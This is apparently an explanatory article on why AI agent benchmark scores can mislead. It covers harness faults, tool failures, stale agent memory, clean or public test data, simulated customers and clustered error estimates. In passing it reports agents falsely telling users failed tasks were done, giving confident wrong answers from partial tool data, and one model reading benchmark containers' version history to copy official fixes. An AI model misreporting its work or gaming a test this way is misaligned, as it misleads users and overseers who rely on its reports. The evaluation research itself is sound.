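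The study's author now uses a script to make fifteen checks before each run, and has made the test database report its errors. Reporting errors matches production only if the real software does so too, and some doesn't. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which four of five production services ignored a field they didn't recognise and gave no error. A designer should therefore send some badly formed queries to the real software and make the test database respond in the same way.

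A fault in the harness can also favour one model over another. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how Marius Buleandra of Anthropic compared a new model with its predecessor on a test for data-analysis agents. The new model scored nine points higher. Before reporting the result, Buleandra read the transcripts and found that the new model habitually added a LIMIT clause to its database queries, which caps the number of rows returned. This happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After Buleandra repaired the defect, much of the gain disappeared.

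The nine points overstated the new model's advantage as an analyst. But if the production harness had contained the same defect, the new model would have served users better until someone fixed it. Before fixing a defect in a test, the evaluator should check whether production also has it.

Some faults arise between two pieces of software that each work properly. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two harnesses gave agents a different version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the one the grader used. When an agent rebuilt a component with its own version, the grader crashed, which caused 13 trials to fail. The company that hosts the model can also cause errors. Epoch AI ran the same models through several hosting companies and found that some refused requests when busy and others cut replies short. To compare the hosts, Epoch counted these errors as failures, which lowered some scores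 substantially. If the law firm plans to use one of those hosts, the errors are part of production and belong in the score. Otherwise, counting them understates the agent's capability. In either case, the firm should record them separately from the agent's own mistakes.

### What happens when tools fail

A test in which every tool works can overstate an agent's capability, because production tools sometimes return errors, hang or give wrong answers. Several experiments in 2026 deliberately introduced such failures. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) based their mix of faults on real reports. They collected 57,240 discussions of problems and changes from 1,774 public projects that connect agents to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. A language model sorted the discussions and found about 14,800 failures.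 Around 70% were explicit errors, and the rest included wrong values, badly formed replies, delays and calls that never returned.

The researchers then ran 25 tasks with two sizes of one open model and three agent harnesses, repeating each combination three times with the faults and six times without them, for 1,350 runs in total. The faults reduced the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model did not keep a greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage. Weak evidence suggested that some harnesses handled the faults better than others.

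The experiment is a stress test, so that 60% drop doesn't predict what would happen in production. The mix of injected faults reflects how often people report each kind of failure, which is weak evidence of how often tools fail. People are also more likely to report a fault that persists, and 91% of the injected faults were permanent. To set a realistic failure rate, the law firm would need the error logs of its own document software.

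Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, found much smaller effects when each fault occurred only once. The study used 1,920 trials of six models on 24 tasks, and counted an agent as having recovered if it left the environment in the same state as a separate fault-free run by the same model. The baseline was 63.3%, the rate at which two fault-free runs matched. Trials with a timeout matched 59.6% of the time, and chance could explain the difference. Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%. The two experiments differ in their tasks and measures, but the contrast suggests that a test needs to reproduce how long faults last as well as how often they occur.

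Kraishan also measured whether the agents noticed the faults. They treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials where the tool returned a plausible wrong value. Some of those reactions may have been false alarms, since agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where nothing was wrong. An instruction to check every result made no difference to the two models that received it. Wrong values hardly affected recovery, but they could still do harm, because an agent can repeat a wrong figure to the user without changing anything in the environment, and a grader that compares only final states won't detect that.

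In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) graded the answers of four agents that worked with real files and databases on 30 tasks, under nine kinds of fault. In 2,100 runs, the agents gave correct answers 19% to 68% of the time and confident wrong answers 6% to 26%. Agents usually admitted that they couldn't finish when the system denied access to a file, but 38% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer when a tool returned only part of the data. One agent read half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750.

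Agents with similar success rates can fail in different ways. DeepSeek-V4 was correct in 68% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 63%, but Haiku gave confident wrong answers more than three times as often. This difference matters to the law firm because a lawyer can follow up when an agent reports that it couldn't open a folder. If the search tool returns only the first 50 of 90 contracts and the agent presents the list as complete, the lawyer won't know to look for the other 40.

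The firm can test for such cases without waiting for its tools to break. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes software that records an agent's tool calls during a normal run, then repeats the run with one of 12 faults added to a tool's response. It replays the recorded responses while the agent makes the same calls, and uses the live tools once the agent makes a different one. The developer can change the agent and repeat the run with the same fault to check whether the change helped. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios, and the weakest passed 77.

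### Tools that change after the agent has learned them

A tool can also change how it works without breaking. Many agents keep notes or records of past tasks so that they don't have to look up how to use a tool each time. Xu and colleagues tested such agents after silent changes to their tools. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail service, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar named the field for an event's participants "attendees", and the other named it "guests". After the change, the calendar accepted the old name without an error but stored the event with no participants.

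Each of six models attempted a final task with no earlier experience, with experience of the current version of the tool, or with experience of the other version. When the documentation left out what a value meant, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest, agents without experience succeeded 63% of the time. Experience of the current version raised this to 100%, and experience of the other version lowered it to 23%. With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, depending on the kind of change, but those with experience of the other version succeeded in only 26% to 49%. They copied their earlier call instead of checking, and in 347 of 348 failed runs they told the user that the task was done.

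Starting every trial with an empty memory can therefore distort the score in either direction. The score is too low for an agent whose production tools stay the same, and too high for one whose tools have just changed. An empty memory can also reverse the ranking of an agent with a memory and one without. To match production, the evaluator should let the agent gain its own experience on the old version of the tools and then switch to the new one. A history written by the researchers is not a good substitute. Xu and colleagues found that a single checking step in such a history removed most of the harm, because the agents copied the check along with the tool call.

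*WebPageBench* (2026) applies the same method to what an agent sees on a screen. It turns 25 web tasks into 87 variants, 82 of which change exactly one control on the page, such as the date picker. Because the instructions and conditions stay the same, a change in the success rate reflects the changed control. The benchmark also checks agents' claims of success against a log of events on the page. Agents claimed success far more often than they succeeded by this check, and the size of the gap depended on the harness.

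### What to report about the setup

To interpret a score, a reader needs to know the agent software, or harness, as well as the model and the benchmark. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues for disclosure, citing cases such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another on the same software tasks. Even naming the harness may not fully explain a score. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tried to reproduce OpenAI's score of 57.7% for GPT-5.4. It obtained 50.5% with a basic command-line harness and 54.7% with OpenAI's own, which left 3 percentage points unexplained.

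CAIS also reports that it gave every task 8 processors, 16 gigabytes of memory and a time limit of 6,000 seconds, and deleted leftover containers between batches. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* adds the prompt, the tools, the token limits and a log of changes. It explains that Epoch excludes 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines. The log is important because a major upgrade in February 2026 raised scores significantly. Epoch then retested key models, and its default chart now omits earlier results.

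For the law firm, a setup statement could look like this:

| Part of the setup | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Computing | 4 processors and 8 GB guaranteed; container stopped at 24 GB; one hour per task |
| Agent harness | Vendor's version 3.2 with the firm's own prompt; 200 steps at most; invalid commands returned with an explanation |
| Model access | Model version, hosting company, dates and times of the runs, number of retries |
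| Tools | Copy of the data room's search tool; one call in 200 times out; unknown fields ignored, as in the real software |
| Memory | Notes from three earlier matters, written by the agent itself |
| Trials | Five per task; two tasks excluded because of damaged files; infrastructure faults counted separately |

With this information, another evaluator could repeat the test, and the firm could compare each entry with its production system. The number of trials matters because scores vary between runs even when the setup stays the same, as Bjarnason and colleagues found. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 percentage points until they know that the setups match.

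## How the data and the simulated users change the score

An agent with the right machine, harness and tools can still get a misleading score if the test's records or simulated customers are easier to deal with than real ones. Test data can be too clean, too small, too complete, too public or too old. Most of these faults make the work easier, so the score overstates the agent's capability, but a few have the opposite effect.

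### Snapshots without irrelevant signals

Datadog sells software for monitoring computer systems. When a system breaks, its agent, Bits Investigation, searches measurements, logs and other records for the cause. Barton, in *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents*, describes how Datadog tests the agent on past incidents. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping software services running.)

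Each test case pairs the true cause of an incident, such as a program that ran out of memory, with a snapshot of the signals available at the time. The agent is not shown the cause. Because the raw measurements expire, the snapshot preserves how the signals relate to one another and the queries the agent would need to find them. The platform rebuilds the setting from the snapshot and runs the agent inside it, isolated from every other case.

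Engineers wrote the first cases by hand from Datadog's own alerts. The company now also builds cases from customers' feedback on real investigations. Bits, Datadog's agent, drafts the cause and gathers the signals, and people review any draft with a low confidence score. This produces far more cases, but the agent helps write the answers it is graded against, so Datadog checked the drafts against human judgements.

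The early snapshots held only the signals tied to the cause. In production, the agent also sees unrelated services, background errors and other false leads, and much of its work is to rule them out. Barton compares testing on these snapshots to "an open-book exam with only the relevant pages", and reports that the agent appeared more accurate in the tests than in real investigations.

The engineers therefore widened the snapshots. They added components that had no part in the failure but belonged to the same platform, team or alert, or had a similar name. Expired signals can't be recovered, so they had to discard many early cases and generate new ones. According to Barton, this "reduced our pass rate by roughly 11%" and the number of cases by 35%. Barton doesn't specify whether the 11% is relative or in percentage points. A pass rate of 80%, for example, would fall to about 71% if it is relative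 and 69% if it is in percentage points. The set of cases also changed, which may explain some of the drop. Barton adds that the wider snapshots made the tests predictive of production, but gives no figures for this.

Irrelevant signals had already misled Datadog's agent before the company had this platform. One feature took the name of the affected service from the alert and gave it to the agent at the start. It worked in a handful of test cases, but in other investigations it pulled in a large amount of irrelevant information and confused the agent's reasoning. The engineers noticed only when the agent began to miss causes widely in internal use. Testing on more incidents might not have caught this if the snapshots had contained only relevant signals, because the feature would have had nothing irrelevant to pull in.

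Datadog now runs its full set of cases every week. One recent run exposed a regression in a new reasoning strategy that had looked great on a small subset.

### Tidy, small and complete records

Small inconsistencies in a database can reveal differences between agents. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested models on customer-support tasks at a simulated retailer of computer parts. In one task, a customer asks about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the database spells "VortexLabs". Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max searched for the brand with the space, found nothing, and told the customer that the shop didn't carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also got an empty result, but then searched by product name. With consistent spelling, all four would probably have found the cards. Clean data therefore tends to raise the scores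 of weaker agents most, and can hide a difference that matters in production. The law firm could hide such a difference by correcting every misspelled company name in its test contracts.

Small datasets remove the need to search. If a database has three tables, or a data room has few enough documents for the agent to read them all, the agent can't fail by looking in the wrong place. *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark* (Brown, 2026) shows how much this can matter. ClickHouse, a database company, gave 28 models 201 questions that its employees had asked an internal data agent. The models worked on a reconstruction of the company's data warehouse, with 18 tables, 865 columns, and invented names and figures in place of the real ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best score, 76.6%.

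Of the 201 questions, 83 required a large group of tables about customers and sales. Models in the top half of the ranking used those tables on 87% to 98% of these questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro used them on only 55%, and scored 20 points lower on these questions than on the rest. A test built only from the warehouse's simpler tables would have overstated what Gemini 2.5 Pro could do, while most leading models' scores would have changed little.

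Completeness is harder to notice because it depends on what the designer discarded. ClickHouse started with 501 candidate questions. It first removed material that wasn't a question and questions that made sense only after an earlier message, which left 475. It then dropped every question that the reconstructed warehouse couldn't answer, which left 243. Three models independently answered each of these, and ClickHouse counted an answer as correct if at least two models agreed on it. It dropped the 39 questions on which no two models agreed, and a legal review removed three more.

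As a result, the agent never has to recognise that the records don't contain the answer, or work out what "those customers" refers to. The 39 disputed questions were probably harder than average too. If Fable 5.1 had failed all of them, its score would have been about 64%. Some of them may have no single right answer, though, so ClickHouse had a reason to leave them out. The method can also make the score too low, because an agent that answers correctly loses the point if two of the three models made the same mistake. Brown acknowledges that nobody knows how often this happens.

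Old data can also raise or lower a score. Datadog tried repeating live investigations, but the systems had changed and the signals had expired, so it had to use snapshots. An ageing snapshot may overstate an agent's capability because it lacks a new product that would confuse the agent, or understate it because it lacks a new naming rule that would make the records easier to search. Datadog limits the problem by adding cases from new incidents.

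### Scores on public and private data

When test data is public, a model may have read the questions, the answers or the surrounding material during training. Several benchmarks therefore compare public data with data that no outsider has seen.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) contains 1,865 software tasks in three sets. The public set has 731 tasks from open-source projects, whose licences discourage companies from training models on the code. The commercial set has 276 tasks from the private code of startups. The held-out set has 858 tasks from different open-source projects, for detecting whether models have overfitted to the public set.

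Every model with a score on both the public and commercial sets does worse on the commercial one. The first results, from 2025, appear in Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's results page. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 17.8%, and GPT-5 from 23.1% to 14.9%. Morph, a company that sells coding tools, compiled newer scores in September 2026. These four models ran in the same agent harness on both sets:

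| Model | Public code | Private code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 7 points on public code and trailed it by almost 4 on private code. The private scores have a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so Claude's lead there could be due to chance. Still, GPT-5.4's public lead would have been a poor reason for a company with private code to choose it. Newer models score much higher on public code, up to 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 in its developer's own harness, but they have no private scores, so the gap between their public and private results is unknown.

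The difference is larger in text-to-SQL tests, where a model turns a plain-language question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. *Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Akbaş, Nehrozoğlu and colleagues, 2026) tested one open model with four methods on three benchmarks. The best method scored 78.7% on Spider, an academic benchmark, and 53.5% on BIRD, which uses public real-world databases. On BEAVER, which uses private company databases, the best score was 5.0%.

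The ranking of the methods also changed. MAC-SQL, which divides the work among three agents, came first on BIRD, third on Spider and last on BEAVER. Its last place means little, because the best and worst methods on BEAVER differed by only about eight correct answers on 621 questions.

*BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024) draws its 9,128 questions and 812 tables from private organisations. The best result in the benchmark's current version is 10.8%, from agents using GPT-5.2. *NIFT-SQL* (2026) still cited that figure in November 2026, but GPT-5.2 is about a year old and today's leading models might do considerably better.

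Even private data can lack information that would help an agent in production. *Beyond the Harness* (2026) describes a method that condenses a company's past queries into reference cards for the agent. The method helped less on BEAVER than on the company's own data, which the paper attributes to BEAVER's lack of records of how people use the databases. If so, BEAVER understates the method's value, but the comparison used only 300 questions, too few to measure such small effects. The law firm could make a similar error if its test left out the summaries and notes that its lawyers would normally share with the agent.

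### Memorised answers or harder data

A lower score on private data doesn't prove that the model had memorised the public answers, because private data may simply be harder. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes measuring the effect of exposure with a matched control, a set of unpublished tasks as difficult as the public ones. For a model m, the estimate is:

inflation gap(m) = score(m, public) − score(m, matched control)

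SWE-Bench Pro's commercial set isn't a matched control for the public set, since a startup's code may differ from open-source code in many ways. The held-out set is a closer match because its designers built it to mirror the public one. But Scale Labs doesn't publish results for it on the leaderboards, so the comparison that would best separate the two explanations is missing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a study of 20 models in which some scores were as much as 16 points higher on public tasks than on matched private ones, but cautions that remaining differences in difficulty may explain part of such a gap.

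OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. Some have tests that require details the instructions don't mention, and others have tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes. OpenAI has withdrawn its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. If the estimate is right, Claude Opus 5.5 must have passed at least about two-thirds of the broken tasks to score 89.9%. An agent can pass a task with a missing requirement by guessing the requirement, remembering the published solution, or finding the solution in the environment, and the score is the same in each case.

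Morph describes a report that the benchmark's containers included each project's full version history, where an agent could look up the official fix. The person who filed the report found that Claude Opus 4.6 exploited this in 21 of 100 tasks. The harness's maintainers closed the report in March 2026, but Scale hasn't stated whether its leaderboard runs used the corrected version.

Comparing old and new tasks of the same kind gives better evidence of familiarity. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) collected recent software problems and tested the agents of the time on them. The best result was 19.25%, while the same setup scored 43.20% on the older SWE-bench. Some of the new tasks came from projects already in SWE-bench. Agents solved 22.96% of these tasks and 18.89% of the others, although the projects already in SWE-bench were more than three times as large. Larger projects should be harder,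 so familiarity is the more natural explanation for this difference. But the difference is only 4 points, compared with 24 between the two benchmarks. The rest of that gap could come from memorised solutions, agents that developers had tuned to the old tasks, or harder new tasks.

To test directly for memorisation, ClickHouse showed each model the first 60% of a question, named the benchmark, and asked for the rest word for word. On Spider's most widely used questions, public since 2018, the model that had memorised the most scored 0.89 for similarity to the original text, where 1 is a perfect match. On ClickHouse's own unpublished questions, the average across models was 0.064, about what chance would produce. Fable 5.1 scored 0.69 on those Spider questions, 0.17 on a set of Spider questions released in 2024, and 0.06 on the unpublished ones. Older public data is therefore riskier, because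 models have had more chances to learn it. The test shows that models had seen public questions, but it doesn't measure how much that raised their benchmark scores.

There is good evidence that BEAVER's data is itself hard. *BEAVER* (2024) reports that the agent's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 30.1% when researchers told it which tables to use, how to join them and what the company's own terms meant. Without these hints, the agent had to work all this out from a large, unfamiliar database. *EntSQL* (2026) lists the kind of knowledge this can require, including a company's internal definitions of its measures and its rules for the fiscal year, which a model can't supply from general knowledge.

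The database software explains some of the difference too. Spider runs on SQLite, a simple database program, whereas BEAVER's databases run on Oracle and MySQL, which use other dialects of SQL. *PolySQL* (2026) found that the accuracy of 16 models dropped by 10.1% when the models switched from SQLite to the dialects that companies use, and that some models changed rank.

Private data doesn't necessarily stay private. Chen and colleagues have released 7,978 of BEAVER's questions and kept the rest as a hidden test set, so future models may train on most of the benchmark. The law firm has an advantage because it can build new tests from its own closed matters. It should be wary of well-known published merger agreements, since a model may have been trained on both the contracts and lawyers' commentary on them.

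### How a model plays the customer

Simulated users raise a separate problem because they react to what the agent does. In τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark with the water bottle task, a second language model plays the customer in all 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. Its script gives the customer's goal and any limits on what the customer will accept, but the model generates most of the wording and much of the behaviour itself.

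The same is true of the successor, τ²-Bench, where the agent may also depend on the simulated customer to carry out a step correctly. If the simulated customer explains everything clearly and stays patient, the agent never has to deal with a confused or annoyed one.

### Real people with the same agent

Two studies in 2026 replaced the simulated customer with real people and kept the agent the same. The larger, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), recruited 451 people to play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three people for each task, and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent used GPT-5.2 and succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones.

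Differences in the transcripts may explain this. People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns, while GPT-4o, playing the customer, did so in 1%. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. A person might open with a first name and a vague request for help with a return, whereas a simulator often gave a full name, email address, order number and date at once, so the agent didn't need to ask for them. Simulators were also less likely to blame the agent when something went wrong.

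The smaller study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), tested an agent based on GPT-4o on 18 shop tasks. It recruited about 40 people in most of its groups, from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and each person completed four tasks. The researchers chose the tasks so that the agent's success rates with a simulated customer were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, averaging 50%. With American participants, the agent's success rate averaged 45.2%.

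That small difference hides larger errors in opposite directions. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On the tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time. Chance explains some of the improvement on the hardest tasks, because an agent that fails five times in a row may still have a fair chance of succeeding on the sixth attempt. But chance is a poor explanation for the drop on the medium tasks. The agent averaged 68% with this simulator over all the shop tasks, so repeating the tasks where it scored 60% should, if anything, have produced a slightly higher score.

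The choice of model to simulate the user also affects the score. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer, the same agent scored 67.0% across all 115 shop tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two companies testing the same agent with different simulators could therefore report scores almost 9 points apart.

A single simulated customer also can't represent everyone an agent will serve. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English, and 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between countries were smaller and could have been due to chance. A business whose customers speak differently from the simulator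 could overestimate how often its agent succeeds, even if the simulator matched the average customer well.

Simulated customers can also lead developers to fix the wrong problems. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and judged who was responsible for each failure. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. Human customers caused the failure more often than simulated ones did, for example by misunderstanding the agent or leaving out part of the request. A developer who saw only the simulated conversations would concentrate on the agent's mistakes and might never teach it to check that it had understood the customer.

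### Were the participants realistic?

The people in both studies followed scripts about orders they had never placed, which weakens the comparison with production. If a participant forgot to mention a second item in the script, the database didn't match the expected result and the agent failed the task. A real customer has no script to depart from and can come back later about the second item. On the other hand, participants had no money at stake, so they may have been more patient than a traveller whose flight has just been cancelled.

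The automatic check is also an imperfect measure of which conversations went well. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check compares the database with a single expected outcome, but a customer may be content with another flight, or unhappy with a correct booking that took too long. The gap between 63.6% and 77.8% is therefore a difference in how often the agent reached the scripted outcome, and the gap in customer satisfaction could be larger or smaller. Faults in the original τ-bench tasks may also affect the exact figures, though both kinds of customer were given the same tasks.

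Making simulators more realistic is difficult. Zhou and colleagues wrote a new prompt based on their findings and tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some of the simulator's behavior became more like that of people, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and its success rates became less accurate. Seshadri and colleagues reduced the error for some groups of users by telling simulators to be less polite. Models trained specifically to imitate people didn't solve the problem. The agent did worse with them than with real people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following the script.

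### Why testers still use simulated customers

Testing agents with people is slow. Seshadri and colleagues allowed 35 to 40 minutes for four conversations. At that pace, testing ten agents on all 165 tasks, with eight trials each, would take people about 2,000 hours. A developer who changed an agent's instructions would have to start again. Simulated customers make it practical to repeat the test after every change, and to run enough trials to measure whether an agent succeeds consistently. Anthropic lists similar advantages for automated tests in general, such as covering thousands of tasks without affecting any real user. Comparing two versions on live customers takes days or weeks and covers only changes the company is willing to release.

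Simulators can also be good enough for comparing agents if they overstate every agent's score by about the same amount, but neither study measured whether they do. Each used one agent for its main results, and Zhou and colleagues repeated their evaluation with a second agent to check the ranking of the simulators. Results from Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the overstatement varies by agent. In the airline tasks they examined, GPT-4 Turbo gave in to demanding customers far more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash, so patient simulated customers would inflate GPT-4 Turbo's score more.

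Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents across many tasks, then rerunning a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds. The law firm could do this with the seller's lawyer, who may answer a question vaguely, answer a different question, or promise a document that never arrives. A simulated lawyer could handle the hundreds of routine test runs. For the two or three best agents, the firm's own lawyers could play that role in a dozen tasks, replying as their opponents did in past deals.

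## Why one domain needs several environments with different data

Suppose the law firm has reproduced one past acquisition well, with the original scans, the real search tool and a believable lawyer for the seller, and now wants 160 tasks. It could write them all about that one data room, which saves the work of preparing others, or spread them over a dozen data rooms from different deals. Both scores would look about equally precise, but under plausible assumptions the single-room score's typical error is almost three times as large.

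### The argument and its exceptions

The reasoning for spreading the tasks runs in four steps:

1. In production, the agent will work with many sets of data.
2. Its chance of success depends on the data.
3. Tasks in the same environment share that environment's quirks.
4. More tasks in one environment therefore can't replace more environments.

The first step holds for a vendor with hundreds of customers, and for the law firm, because each acquisition brings a new data room. It doesn't hold for an agent that works with only one company's data, such as ClickHouse's internal data agent. The oddities of ClickHouse's warehouse don't distort a test of that agent, since it will meet the same oddities in production. One well-matched environment is enough there, and adding another company's data would make the test less accurate. But even one company's data changes over time, so the tester might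 use snapshots from several months.

A benchmark for business software offers a direct check of the second step. Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025), in *CRMArena-Pro*, built two simulated companies on Salesforce, a system for managing sales and customer service. One company sells to businesses and has 29,101 records. The other sells to consumers and has 54,569. The agent has the same tools, the same database layout and the same 19 kinds of task in both, with 100 questions of each kind per company. In the single-turn version, the question contains everything the agent needs. In the multi-turn version, the agent has to get missing details from a simulated user. These are the overall scores of five of the nine models:

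| Model | Single-turn, business seller | Single-turn, consumer seller | Multi-turn, business seller | Multi-turn, consumer seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.1% | 58.3% | 35.1% | 30.0% |
| o1 | 47.5% | 49.5% | 32.5% | 30.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.6% | 37.5% | 23.7% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.7% | 26.5% | 21.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.3% | 18.6% | 19.3% | 15.8% |

In the single-turn version, six of the nine models did better at the company selling to consumers than at the one selling to businesses, but in the multi-turn version all nine did worse at the consumer company. Llama 4 Maverick ranked fifth at the business company and last at the consumer company. The models are old, so their scores are a weak guide to how current agents would perform, but the reversal shows that test results from one company can mislead a buyer at another.

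The cause is unclear. Huang and colleagues suggest that the larger number of records may hurt models that handle long inputs poorly, but that wouldn't explain why most models did better with those records in the single-turn version. The researchers also wrote separate questions for each company, so some of the difference may come from the questions. Most of the gaps are a few points, and the smaller ones could be due to chance. But the same procedure generated both companies' data, and real companies probably differ more than these two do.

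The third step is easy to believe when a quirk affects many tasks. At the simulated retailer whose database spelled a brand "VortexLabs", an agent that gives up after one empty search will probably fail every task about that brand. In a data room full of bad scans, an agent that can't read them will fail most of its tasks. But if each task uses different files written by different people, the tasks may have very little in common. A tester can measure how much they share.

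### The error that more tasks can't remove

The usual statistical model splits each result into three parts:

Y<sub>ij</sub> = μ + u<sub>i</sub> + e<sub>ij</sub>

Y<sub>ij</sub> is the agent's score on task j in environment i. The overall mean, μ, is the agent's average score over the whole deployment population, which is what the tester wants to know. The environment effect, u<sub>i</sub>, is how much easier or harder environment i is than average for this agent. The task effect, e<sub>ij</sub>, covers everything else, including the task's difficulty and chance variation between runs.

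The total variance of a single result, σ², is the sum of the variance of the environment effects, σ<sub>u</sub>², and the variance of the task effects, σ<sub>e</sub>². The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the environments' share of the total, σ<sub>u</sub>²/σ². If ρ is 0, the environment a task comes from makes no difference. If ρ is 1, every task in an environment gives the same result, so a second task there adds no information.

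Now suppose the test has k environments with m tasks in each, so that the total number of tasks is n = km. The average score contains k independent environment effects and n independent task effects, so its variance is:

σ<sub>u</sub>²/k + σ<sub>e</sub>²/n

Adding tasks to the existing environments shrinks only the second term. Replacing σ<sub>u</sub>² with ρσ², σ<sub>e</sub>² with (1 − ρ)σ², and k with n/m turns the expression into:

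(σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance the average would have if all n tasks were independent. The factor in square brackets, called the design effect, is how much grouping the tasks inflates that variance.

The law tasks in *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) come from 12 environments, and the best score on them is a pass rate of 25.9%. At that rate, a single pass-or-fail result has a variance of 0.259 × 0.741, or about 0.192. With 160 tasks, each run once, the standard error (the typical distance between the test's average and the true one) would be √(0.192/160), or 3.5 percentage points, if the tasks were independent.

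Suppose ρ is 0.1. With 12 environments, there are about 13.3 tasks in each, the design effect is 2.23, and the standard error rises to 5.2 points. With 40 environments of four tasks each, the standard error is 3.9 points. With one environment, the design effect is 16.9 and the standard error is 14.2 points, so the 160 tasks give only as much precision as about nine independent ones. Even an unlimited number of tasks in that environment would reduce the standard error only to 13.9 points.

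The value of 0.1 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The table gives the standard error in percentage points for 160 tasks:

| Environments | Tasks in each | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 7.1 | 14.2 | 24.2 |
| 12 | about 13 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| 40 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| 160 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Published results suggest that ρ varies a great deal. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide from Anthropic, reports standard errors for three question-and-answer tests, with and without allowing for groups of related questions. Allowing for these groups raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics problems into ten languages, and from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to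 0.51.

If all groups within a test are the same size, the design effect implies a ρ of roughly 0.3 for MGSM, 0.5 for DROP and 0.1 for RACE-H. But a passage of text differs from an agent's environment, so these values may not apply to agents. The same calculation on *CRMArena-Pro*'s two companies gives a ρ below 0.03, even for Llama 4 Maverick's 8.8-point drop. Two companies are far too few for a reliable estimate, and their common origin probably makes it too low.

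The law firm should therefore estimate ρ from its own tests. With 12 data rooms and 13 tasks in each, the rooms' average scores would have a standard deviation of about 12 points if ρ were 0 and about 18 if ρ were 0.1. Twelve rooms are enough to detect strong clustering, but not to distinguish a ρ of 0.05 from 0.1.

### Why a single environment hides its own error

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that doesn't need a separate estimate of ρ. The tester subtracts the overall average from each task's score and adds up the differences within each environment. The tester then squares these totals, adds the squares, divides by n², and takes the square root. The differences within an environment add up to a large total when its tasks go well or badly together, and mostly cancel when they vary independently.

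With one environment, the differences are measured from that environment's own average, so they always add up to zero. The clustered standard error is then zero too, however wrong the score may be. The ordinary formula doesn't help either. It uses the spread of the tasks around their average, and an environment effect moves all the tasks together without changing that spread much. In the worked example, the ordinary formula would typically report an error of about 3.3 points when the real one is 14.2. (For an agent that will only ever work in that environment, 3.3 points would be the right figure.)

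If an agent passes 40% of the tasks in one data room, the agent may be better than average or the room may be easier than average, and the results can't show which. Writing another thousand tasks for the same room or repeating every trial would reduce the reported error but leave the real error almost unchanged. A second environment gives the first evidence of how much environments differ, though two are still too few to measure it well. Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are only a few environments, so a tester with five or six should treat them as a lower limit.

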